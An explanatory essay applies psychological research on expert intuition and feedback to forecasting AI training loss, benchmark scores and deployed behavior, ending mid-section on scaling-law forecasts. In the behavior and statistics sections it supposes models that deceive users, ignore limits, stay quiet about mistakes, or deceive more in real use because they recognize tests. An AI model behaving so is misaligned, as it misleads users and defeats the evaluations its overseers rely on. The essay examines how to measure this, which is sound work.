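# Feedback and expert intuition about AI training loss, capabilities and behavior

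## When expert intuition can be trusted, and three things AI researchers try to predict

Expert intuition is the ability to judge a situation quickly and well without working through the reasons. Psychologists have studied it in chess players, nurses, firefighters and stockbrokers since the 1940s. They broadly agree that it can be trusted only when the expert's environment has stable patterns and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

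AI researchers also make judgments of this kind. Before an expensive training run, they judge how well the new model will predict text, how it will score on math and programming tests, and how it will behave once the public is using it. Their forecasts appear to be good for text prediction, less good for test scores and worst for behavior. One possible reason, drawn from the psychology of expertise, is that the feedback researchers get worsens in the same order. It is not clear how much of the difference this explains.

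### Intuition as recognition

The standard account of when expert intuition can be trusted is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgments went wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying professionals whose intuitions worked. They expected to disagree but agreed most of the time, and they subtitled the article "A Failure to Disagree".

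Each of them had an early case in mind. Kahneman's came from the Israeli army, where, as a young psychologist, he assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and an interview. After each assessment, he felt that he knew the candidate and could predict how the man would do in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling did not go away.

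Klein studied fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire. He and his colleagues found that a commander usually thought of only one option, rather than comparing two as they had expected. The commander imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it if it wouldn't work. This succeeded because the first option was generally a good one, drawn from the many patterns he had learned over more than a decade of real and imagined fires.

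Herbert Simon, who had studied chess masters, defined intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition," and his definition fits both cases. A cue in the situation brings stored information to mind, and that information supplies the answer. Simon and a colleague estimated that a chess master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight.

The expert doesn't have to be able to name the cue. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Interviewers asked them to recall particular incidents and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became a training program.

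If skilled intuition is recognition, there must be cues worth recognizing, and the expert must have had an adequate chance to learn them. Kahneman and Klein use the word "validity" for the strength and stability of the relation between cues an expert could observe and what happens next. A burning building very likely shows signs that it is about to collapse, and so does an infant who is about to fall visibly ill. Stocks give even a talented, experienced trader very little to recognize, because if anyone could use public information to predict how a share would do, buyers would already have acted on it and the price would have moved.

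Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting in the same class as stock picking. Their evidence was a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated specialists forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Because the failure was so consistent, Kahneman and Klein blamed the environment and concluded that the task was "simply impossible". They also pointed to the role of chance in history. Hitler, Stalin and Mao could each have been born a girl, and they argued that the twentieth century would then have gone very differently, in ways nobody could specify.

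That verdict now looks too strong. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about two things that change slowly, the spread of nuclear weapons and the position of national borders. The forecasts looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. On the 25-year nuclear questions, Tetlock and colleagues report an AUC of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists. (The AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it did not, so random guessing gives 0.5.) They suspect that the questions were fairly easy and the forecasters unusually gifted. Even so, part of a domain thought to be unpredictable turned out to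 be regular, and people could only learn which part by checking the forecasts against what happened.

An environment can be highly valid and still uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker and bridge as high-validity games, even though good players lose many hands. The cards and the bidding have a stable statistical relation to the odds, and a player who learns that relation finds favorable bets more often. Weather forecasts can also be reliable without being certain. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, cite research from the 1970s in which it rained 90% of the time when meteorologists had forecast a 90% chance of rain.

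The chance to learn is separate from validity, and an expert can have one without the other. Someone who guesses coin flips gets instant, perfect feedback but never improves, because there is no pattern to learn. Firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose heat shielding has been damaged in an unexpected way face a fire that follows regular physics, but they have never practiced on one like it. More experience would help the firefighters but not the coin guesser, so when an expert predicts badly, it is useful to know whether they lack practice or there is no pattern to learn.

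The amount of practice needed varies enormously. Chess masters need about 10,000 hours, while a small child needs far fewer than thousands of examples to learn to tell dogs from cats. Rapid, unequivocal feedback matters as much as the amount of practice. Some of the experience can be second-hand. Fire commanders learn from fires they have only talked about, and Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students learn the results of thousands of past studies before they treat anyone. AI researchers can likewise learn from other laboratories' training runs if someone publishes the results.

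### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Feedback can mislead even when it is plentiful and clear. The psychologist Robin Hogarth coined the term "wicked environment" for a setting in which feedback is missing or misleading, so that experience teaches wrong intuitions. His best-known example, taken from the medical writer Lewis Thomas, is a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid fever in its early stages. The physician believed the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt patients' tongues with his fingers before making a diagnosis. The patients he picked out did go on to develop typhoid, but he was spreading it himself because he did not wash his hands. As far as he could tell, his record was perfect, and each success made him more confident in his method.

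Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) later made the idea more exact in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. They separate the setting in which a person learns from the setting in which the person has to predict, and ask how well the two match. Their running example is a manager who hires people based on a test. If he never hires low scorers, he never finds out how they would have done. If the people he hires get excellent mentors, their good work reflects the mentoring as well as whatever the test measured. In both cases, his experience differs systematically from what he wants to know.

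In this scheme, a noisy environment can still be kind, Hogarth's word for the opposite of wicked, as long as any mismatch between the cases people learn from and the cases they predict is due to chance alone. Predictions may even be worse in a very noisy kind environment than in a mildly wicked one. But chance errors tend to average out as people see more cases, whereas a manager who has only ever seen high scorers can watch a thousand more without learning anything about people who scored lower.

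In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002), Hogarth warned that people in wicked environments can also learn to be confident in responses that are quite inaccurate. An AI developer who uses a model's behavior in tests to predict how it will behave with the public is learning in one setting and predicting in another. This makes the environment wicked if the model behaves differently in the two settings.

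### Where an expert's skill stops

Skill is uneven within real professions, although so far "expert" has meant a person who is either skilled or not. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, noticed that two bodies of research had reached opposite conclusions about experts, and argued that they had looked at different tasks. The researchers who found flawed judgment had mostly studied people who assess behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while those who found competence had concentrated on static subjects such as physics. Shanteau reviewed the evidence by occupation, and Kahneman and Klein reproduce the result.

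| How experienced professionals performed | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Well | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poorly | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
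| Well in some tasks and poorly in others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Most of the experts who did well judge things such as soil, grain, stars and ledgers, while most of those who did poorly have to predict human behavior. Insurance analysts are an exception, because they did well even though much of their work also depends on how people behave. They deal with many people at once, and average behavior is much steadier than any one person's.

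Nurses, physicians and auditors are skilled at some of their profession's tasks but have little or no skill at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. An auditor may be expert on accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Financial analysts can be good at valuing companies, and Larrick and Feiler describe a wide consensus on such valuations, but predicting the next change in a company's share price is close to hopeless.

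The analyst may feel equally sure in both cases. Kahneman and Klein found no subjective signal that distinguishes intuitions based on skill from those based on a mental shortcut. People's confidence often depends on how consistent the available evidence is, so a few weak facts that agree can make them very confident. Professionals also get ample feedback on their short-term judgments, much of it deservedly positive, but they learn about their long-term failures late, rarely and ambiguously. They then carry the confidence they earned on one task over to related ones.

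Klein's experts seemed less prone to this. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence, and they know which colleague is better placed to answer. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. These conditions also produce skill, so people who work without them may lack both the skill and the caution. An AI researcher who has watched hundreds of training runs has good reason to trust a hunch about the next one. The same researcher may feel just as sure about whether the finished model will lie to its users, but have far less experience to base that judgment on.

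### Loss, benchmark scores and behavior

A language model gets most of its knowledge in a long first stage called pretraining, in which it works through an enormous quantity of text and adjusts itself to predict what comes next. It does so one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model spreads its bets over all possible next tokens. The pretraining loss is its average error at this game, and for a text of *N* tokens the formula is

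*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(actual next token, given the text before it)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token one chance in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08, and at one chance in seven the figure would be 1.95. The loss cannot fall to zero on ordinary text, because some of what people write next is unpredictable even to a perfect reader.

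A typical prediction about loss is that a training run with ten times the computing power of the last one will end at 1.95, give or take 0.01. When the run ends, researchers can check the prediction against the measured loss, and nobody disputes that number.

Researchers predict loss with scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate it to model size, the amount of text or the amount of computation. The formula is usually a power law, which looks like a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. According to *Emergent abilities of large language models* (2022), researchers had by then traced such curves over a more than ten-million-fold range.

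Customers and governments care less about a model's loss than about what it can do, which researchers measure with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice test of language understanding on which guessing earns 25%. Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), got 60% of MMLU right. Predicting that score while DeepMind was building the model would have been bold, because every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters had scored under 30%.

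A benchmark shows what a model can do when given a task, while a disposition is what it tends to do across situations, including those nobody set up as a test. For example, a model may tend to deceive users or ignore the limits they set. A researcher might predict that an assistant that handles a company's email, after sending a confidential message to the wrong person, will report the mistake to its user in at least 99 out of 100 cases. This prediction is meaningful, but checking it is unlike reading off a loss, because someone has to decide what counts as reporting the mistake and which companies and messages to include. Someone also has to find the cases in which the assistant kept quiet, which people are least likely to notice.

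### The predictability gradient

The predictability gradient is the claim that pretraining loss is easier to forecast than benchmark scores, which are in turn easier to forecast than behavior in use. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, is an early statement of the contrast behind this claim. It describes large models as paradoxical because their loss falls predictably as developers spend more on training, but nobody can know ahead of time which specific capabilities they will have or what they will produce for a given user.

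The sharpest example from Ganguli and colleagues is three-digit addition. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered correctly less than 1% of the time, but accuracy rose to 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Someone extrapolating from the small models would have expected the largest one to get almost every problem wrong. To explain how this can happen while the loss falls smoothly, Ganguli and colleagues compare it to the weather, where a single day is much harder to predict than a seasonal average. Three-digit addition is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict, so accuracy on it can jump while the overall loss barely changes.

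Their examples of behavior differ because part of the difficulty is knowing what to ask a model. A company had adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy role-playing game, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues also tested language models on a task they weren't designed for, predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm built for the purpose, and it showed a similar racial bias. A model's response can be hard to predict even when the question is known. When they asked an AI assistant to say something offensive, it listed offenses by other AI systems and got the details wrong.

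This is good evidence that surprises happen, but it doesn't establish the gradient. Ganguli and colleagues plotted scores against model size, and a sharp bend in a curve doesn't show that anyone's forecast failed. An expert who knew something about how models learn arithmetic might have seen the bend coming. The paper also contrasts the general with the specific, which is not quite the same as contrasting loss with behavior. In its results, the toxicity of the models' text, meaning how rude or disrespectful it was, rose smoothly on average with model size, even though toxicity is a matter of behavior. Conversely, a model's error on a single token in a particular sentence might be quite hard to guess, although the loss averaged over billions of tokens is not.

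Official assessments nonetheless broadly agree. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large panel of experts, as finding that new capabilities and behavior are often difficult to predict, "even for developers". The same passage warns that benchmark results alone are not a reliable guide to how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. If so, a forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about what happens after release.

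Testing the gradient requires a careful definition of "worse." Loss is a small number with several decimal places, a benchmark score is a percentage, and the rate at which a model deceives people may be one in a thousand or one in a million, so an error of 0.05 means something different on each scale. It is fairer to measure how much an expert improves on a simple guess, such as assuming that the next model will do exactly what the last one did, and how often the truth falls inside the range the expert gave beforehand.

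Kahneman and Klein's two conditions explain the gradient, perhaps too easily. Loss follows a stable curve that researchers see constantly. Benchmark scores follow rougher curves, and dispositions appear rarely and in settings unlike the ones where developers were looking. But Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-range politics was unpredictable because experts kept failing to predict it. The same reasoning would be circular here, since it would infer that model behavior is irregular from researchers' poor predictions, then use that irregularity to explain the poor predictions. The later results on nuclear weapons show that inferring irregularity from failed predictions can also be mistaken.

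Regularity and feedback can explain forecasters' success only if they are measured separately from it. One can count how many outcomes researchers see and how soon, repeat an experiment to find out how much its result varies, or check whether a formula can beat the experts with the same information. These measurements might also reveal differences between loss, benchmark scores and behavior that are unrelated to either condition. It is therefore an open question whether the two conditions explain all of the differences in forecasting success, explain some of them, or only restate them.

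## How much each piece of feedback teaches: number, noise, delay and accuracy

Feedback can be measured in four ways: how many outcomes an expert sees, how much each one varies by chance, how long it takes to arrive, and whether it is the outcome the expert was trying to predict. Number, noise and delay determine feedback density, which is how many informative outcomes an expert sees in a given time, relative to the number needed to learn a regularity. Feedback accuracy is separate, because an expert can get many prompt, clear outcomes that differ systematically from the ones the expert was trying to predict.

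A poor forecasting record doesn't show which of these problems caused it, or whether feedback was the cause at all. Psychologists have an equation for working out whether an expert hasn't learned the cues or the cues in the environment carry little information.

### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured judgment as a lens, with the environment on one side, the person's thinking on the other, and cues connecting the two (Brunswik Society, 2025). For example, a forecaster can use today's temperature and rainfall as cues to tomorrow's weather, but these cues sometimes suggest the wrong forecast.

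To turn the picture into numbers, researchers ask a person to judge many cases and then fit two formulas, each a weighted sum of the same cues. One formula predicts what actually happened, and the other predicts what the person said would happen. The lens model equation, the basis of a review of such studies by Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combines them:

accuracy = *G* · *Re* · *Rs* + *C* · √(1 − *Re*²) · √(1 − *Rs*²)

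Accuracy here is the correlation between the person's judgments and the outcomes. The other terms are correlations too, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no linear relation.

- *Re* is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula that best predicts them. It measures how predictable the environment is from these cues.
- *Rs* is the correlation between the person's judgments and the formula that best predicts those judgments. It is high when the person weighs the cues in the same way every time.
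- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It measures how well the person has learned which cues matter and by how much.
- *C* is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is above zero when the person picks up something real that a weighted sum misses, such as a cue that matters only in combination with another.

The square roots measure how much the formulas leave unexplained in the outcomes and the judgments, so *C* matters little when both formulas fit well.

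Inconsistency alone can make an expert much less accurate. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments and tried it on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A formula always gives the same judgment for the same test results, so its *Rs* is 1, and when *C* is small its accuracy is *G* · *Re* instead of the clinician's *G* · *Re* · *Rs*.

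Two equally consistent experts (*Rs* = 0.9, *C* = 0) can have similar accuracy for different reasons. One has learned the cues very well (*G* = 0.9) but works in an environment where even the best formula reaches only *Re* = 0.4. Her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.32. The other works in a highly predictable environment (*Re* = 0.95) but has learned little about it (*G* = 0.4), so his accuracy is 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.34. Anyone who saw only their track records would rate them about the same. But if both learned the cues perfectly, his accuracy would rise to 0.86 and hers only to 0.36.

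*Re*, which Larrick and Feiler treat as a limit on how well anyone can do over time, is a limit only for the cues the researcher has chosen. If the formula leaves out an important cue, or if the true relation isn't a weighted sum, *Re* will be low even if the world is quite predictable. So a low *Re* for model behavior might only mean that nobody has yet found the right thing to measure.

Badly measured outcomes cause a similar problem. If a psychologist predicts depression correctly but the prediction is checked with an unreliable questionnaire, the psychologist will seem less accurate than they are. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error, which may have led them to misread the differences between studies.

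### Practice in noisy settings

People seem able to learn cues despite noise, although noise may make what they learn less useful. The published version of Karelaia and Hogarth's review, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 task environments. Karelaia and Hogarth found similar levels of cognitive performance, the part of accuracy that depends on the person, in noisy and predictable environments. But experimenters usually give participants the cues, while experts at work often have to discover them, and noise may do more damage there.

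*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies with a total of 11,135 participants to estimate how much of the variation in performance between people was associated with differences in deliberate practice, defined as structured activity designed to improve performance. Practice accounted for 24% of the variation in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency.

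These percentages are approximate. The team published a correction, *Corrigendum* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2018), and *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives an overall figure of 14%, compared with 12% in the original article. The coders also judged predictability by how much a situation can change while a person is acting and how many actions are possible, which is slightly different from validity, or how well cues predict an outcome.

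The lens model shows how practice could improve accuracy less in noisy settings even if people learn equally well there. Suppose practice raises *G* from 0.5 to 0.9, with *Rs* again at 0.9. Where *Re* is 0.95, accuracy rises from 0.43 to 0.77. Where *Re* is 0.4, it rises only from 0.18 to 0.32, because chance hides much of the difference between people who have practiced and people who haven't.

How much practice matters overall is in dispute. K. Anders Ericsson, the psychologist who made deliberate practice famous with a 1993 study of violinists, rejected 87 of the 88 studies that Macnamara and colleagues had analyzed because they did not meet his criteria. Hambrick and colleagues reply that he had earlier cited several of the rejected studies in support of his own view. *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* reports that Ericsson and Harwell's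 reanalysis, which used stricter criteria and adjusted for measurement error, put the share of performance differences explained by practice above 50%. When Macnamara and colleagues made such an adjustment to their own data, their figure rose only from 12% to 19%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from which studies each side counts.

The figure for professions, about 1%, deserves little weight, even though it might seem the most relevant to AI researchers. It rests on seven results from 321 people in computer programming, military flying, soccer refereeing and insurance sales. It also measures how much of the variation between people practice explains, which can be small even when each person improves a lot. If everyone trained equally and improved equally, practice would explain none of that variation. Hambrick and colleagues describe an early experiment in which a student who trained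 for more than 200 hours went from remembering 7 random digits to remembering 79.

People need very different amounts of practice to master the same game. Members of a Buenos Aires chess club who became masters reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice. So we can't conclude that an AI researcher is skilled just from how many outcomes they have seen, although a very low number is good reason for doubt.

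When cues are noisy, experts may do better by relying on a formula than by gathering more experience. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, asked people to use five cues to judge whether a prospective juror favored physician-assisted suicide. Participants could look at the answers of an equation that got 77% of the jurors right, but they seldom did. They performed worse than the equation and were highly overconfident. In the learning studies that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, the most effective form of feedback was information about the task. For an AI researcher, that might mean studying a curve fitted to a hundred training runs rather than watching the runs finish one at a time.

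### What delay costs

A weather forecaster who makes one prediction a day sees about 3,650 outcomes in ten years. Someone whose predictions take five years to resolve can complete only two rounds in that time. Making many predictions in each round helps, but they all cover the same five years, so a single unexpected event could make most of them wrong.

Delay also makes each outcome harder to interpret, because other things happen in the meantime. Larrick and Feiler give the example of emergency-room physicians, who see the immediate result of a treatment but not its full long-term effects. Even if they heard about a patient a year later, the outcome would partly reflect other doctors' treatments and the patient's own behavior. And the patients who come back are a biased sample of those they treated.

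Expecting prompt feedback may itself improve judgment. Larrick and Feiler cite research in which people who received no feedback greatly overestimated their performance, but became more modest when they expected to learn their results soon. Forecasters who will have changed jobs by the time their prediction can be checked have less reason to be modest.

In a fast-moving field, late feedback may also be about a model that has already been replaced. If a developer replaces its model every six months and a certain harm takes two years to show, the developer will have released several newer models by the time it discovers the harm. Whether the lesson still applies depends on how much the newer models resemble the old one.

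### How many outcomes are enough

Experts are poor at guessing how much data they need. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked sophisticated methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would use in various experiments. Their intuitive answers were wrong, even though they knew the relevant rules. Tversky and Kahneman advised calculating the number of cases instead of relying on intuition.

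Suppose researchers want to know whether version B of a model differs from version A. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if it isn't (the 5% level). The number of independent outcomes they need from each version, or arm, is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ*/*δ*)² ≈ 15.7 × (*σ*/*δ*)²

where *δ* is the difference they want to detect and *σ* is the standard deviation of a single outcome, a measure of its noise. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. Because the ratio is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of outcomes needed.

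The values below are illustrative. Real ones have to come from repeated experiments.

| Comparison | Difference to detect (*δ*) | Noise in one outcome (*σ*) | Needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 0.01 | 0.003 | About 2 training runs |
| Benchmark score near 60% | 2 percentage points (0.02) | 0.49 | About 9,400 items |
| Rare behavior, at 1 or 2 cases in 100,000 trials | 1 in 100,000 (0.00001) | About 0.004 | About 2.4 million trials |

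For loss, the difference between versions is more than three times the noise, so two runs of each version are enough if researchers already know the noise from earlier work. If they had to estimate the noise from the same few runs, they would want a third run of each version. The noise is small partly because each run's loss is an average over a vast number of tokens.

A benchmark item is usually either right or wrong. At 60% accuracy, the standard deviation of one answer is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49, which is about 25 times the two-point difference the researchers are looking for. They can use far fewer items by giving both versions the same ones and comparing the answers pair by pair. If A is right and B is wrong on 4% of the items, B is right and A is wrong on 6%, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest, about 2,000 shared items are enough to detect the difference. The items still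 have to be independent, because ten rewordings of one algebra problem give much less information than ten different problems.

Even 9,400 items would show only that these two models differ. To learn whether the training method behind version B generally gives better scores, the researchers would have to train several models with each method, since two models trained the same way may also score differently.

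Rare behavior is hard to measure even before testers make any comparison. Suppose they run 300,000 trials and never see the model deceive anyone. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) for small *p*. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* trials with no cases, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here the limit is 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000.

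This figure is an upper limit. The true rate could be zero, or it could be high enough to matter. A model that has ten million conversations a day and deceives someone in 1 out of 100,000 of them would do so 100 times a day. Distinguishing that rate from one twice as high takes more than 2 million trials per arm, which would typically produce about 24 cases in one arm and about 47 in the other.

No one could develop an intuition about such a rate by using the model. A researcher who had read 10,000 conversations would still have about a 90% chance of never having seen the behavior. Reading another 10,000 would probably make the researcher more confident without teaching them much more about the rate.

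The table counts only outcomes, so it doesn't prove that loss is thousands of times easier to learn about than benchmark scores. A training run can cost millions of dollars, while a benchmark item may cost less than a cent. The comparison also depends on which differences someone cares about. With the same noise, detecting a loss difference of 0.001 would take about 140 runs per arm, which hardly anyone could afford at full scale, whereas detecting a ten-point difference on the benchmark would take fewer than 400 items. A fair comparison would use differences that matter equally in practice and count money and time as well as outcomes.

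### Outcomes the expert never sees

All these calculations assume that the outcomes are a fair sample of what the expert wants to predict. But people act on their judgments, and their actions determine which outcomes they see. In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth made this selective feedback part of their explanation for why people have so much confidence in judgments that are often wrong.

They built a formal model of this process, which Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) summarize in *Behavioral Decision Theory*. The model combines the quality of a person's judgment with other influences on success, including the base rate (how many cases would turn out well anyway), the selection ratio (what fraction the person picks) and the effects of being picked. They found a wide range of conditions in which people could learn to be overconfident in poor judgment and remain overconfident.

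To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 60% of applicants would do well in the job, and Hogarth's hiring manager, who has no skill at judging people, hires at random. Then 60% of his hires would succeed without any help. If good training helps a quarter of the others succeed too, the success rate rises to 70%, and his record looks respectable.

Hiring only the top-rated applicants can also make a manager with a little skill look more skilled than he is. Suppose his ratings correlate 0.3 with later performance and both follow a normal distribution. Without any help from training, about 69% of his hires will succeed if he takes the top half of applicants, and about 79% if he takes the top tenth, even though his judgment is the same in both cases. Similarly, an AI developer that releases only the models that pass its safety tests never finds out how the rejected ones would have behaved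 in public.

People don't readily notice the gap. Einhorn and Hogarth point out that to turn a count of successes into a probability, a person must also pay attention to the times the event did not happen. That takes more attention and memory, and in experiments with simulated opinion polls, people remembered counts.

Feedback can also show only that a value is above or below some limit. Larrick and Feiler describe shop managers trying to learn the demand for a product. When stock is left over, the managers know demand exactly, because it equals what they sold. When they sell out, they know only that demand was higher than their stock. People in this position underestimate average demand, even with training in the basic principles and a financial incentive to be accurate. A benchmark has the same problem once models get nearly every item right, because a perfect score shows only that the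 model's ability exceeds what the test can measure.

An expert can sometimes fix selective feedback by experiment, but may get worse results while doing so. Einhorn and Hogarth imagine a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. They do tip well, but perhaps because of the service. To find out, he could serve some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, though he will lose money if his intuition was right.

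### Why more trials do not cure a biased test

When a test differs systematically from real use, the expected squared error of the resulting estimate is

error² = bias² + *σ*²/*n*

and running more trials shrinks only *σ*²/*n*. The bias stays exactly where it was.

Suppose a model deceives people in 1 out of 100,000 test conversations but in 2 out of 100,000 real ones, perhaps because it sometimes recognizes a test. After 300,000 test conversations, testers would typically have found 3 cases, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.9 per 100,000. That interval is wide, but it includes the real-world rate of 2. After 30 million, they would typically have found 300 cases, and the interval would narrow to about 0.9 to 1.1, which excludes the real-world rate. Both intervals are calculated correctly, but they estimate the rate in test conversations rather than in real ones.

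For common behavior, a modest sample of real use is better than a huge number of tests. Suppose a model ignores a user's instructions in 2% of tests but in 5% of real conversations. A thousand randomly chosen real conversations would give an estimate of about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points, while a million tests would give a very precise estimate of 2%. But a thousand real conversations would almost certainly contain no example of something that happens twice in 100,000. To measure behavior that rare, developers need many more trials, and the easiest way to get them is to generate artificial ones, which may not resemble real use.

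## Pretraining loss: frequent, cheap and accurate feedback

A researcher predicting pretraining loss can see thousands of outcomes in a day, and each usually measures exactly what they were trying to predict. The best published forecasts have been within 1% of the actual loss. Researchers have still made expensive mistakes about loss, often by applying lessons from small models to much larger ones.

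### How the feedback arrives

Marin is an AI lab that publishes its code, data and training logs as it works. In November 2026 it finished pretraining its largest model so far, with 535 billion parameters. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the run covered 18 trillion tokens in steps of about 46 million. That is about 390,000 steps in about eleven weeks, or roughly one every 17 seconds.

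Researchers get feedback fastest from small runs. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters, each in less than an hour on a single graphics processor. If researchers increase the training text in step with the model, the compute a run needs grows with the square of the model's size. One run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) trained 255 small models.

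Old runs are also useful for practicing prediction. The interactive page *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets a reader choose how much of a finished run to reveal, and several formulas predict the final loss from that part. The reader can check these predictions immediately because the final loss is already known.

Training loss can occasionally mislead. Code is easier to predict than most prose, so a model that trains on more code has a lower loss without being better. Dial warns against comparing two of Marin's runs for this reason. In an earlier run, Marin 32B, the training loss suddenly moved to a new level and stayed there, but the validation loss, measured on text kept out of training, did not move. Marin traced the shift to a poor method of shuffling data, which had put related texts next to each other.

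### From small runs to a forecast

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularized the most widely used formula for loss in 2022, in their paper on a model called Chinchilla:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Researchers fit the other five values to the results of their own runs. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite text.

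Hoffmann and colleagues published the values *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, these values give the following losses.

| Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for finite model | Penalty for finite text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.91 |

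Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, so each row needs 100 times as much computation as the one above it. Each step down the table halves the two penalties together. More generally, if researchers divide a budget of *C* operations between parameters and text in the best way, the formula gives

*L* − *E* ∝ *C*^(−αβ/(α+β))

With these values the exponent is about −0.15, so ten times the computation reduces the loss above *E* by about 30%. In *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, Weng (2026) regards dividing the budget well as the core purpose of scaling laws.

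To forecast a large run, researchers first choose a recipe, which consists of the model design, the data, and rules for how settings should change with size. They then train models of different sizes at each of several small compute budgets, giving the larger models less text so that every run at a given budget uses the same amount of compute. The smallest models do badly because they are too small, and the largest because they are trained on too little text. Plotted against model size, the losses at each budget therefore form a U with the best size at the bottom. Researchers draw a curve through the bottoms of the U's and extend it to the large budget to get the forecast. They can also fit all five values to all the runs at once, then put the large model's *N* and *D* into the formula.

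OpenAI used a simpler version for GPT-4, with computation as the only variable. According to its 2023 technical report, it accurately forecast the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began but published it only after training ended, and it kept the model's size and data secret.

### Forecasts registered in advance

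Marin publishes its forecasts before the result is known, so it cannot quietly adjust the curve afterward. Its first large success was Delphi, a family of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOPs. Marin fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and used it to forecast the final loss of the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and was trained on about 600 billion tokens. The forecast extrapolated 300-fold in compute beyond the fitted runs and was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

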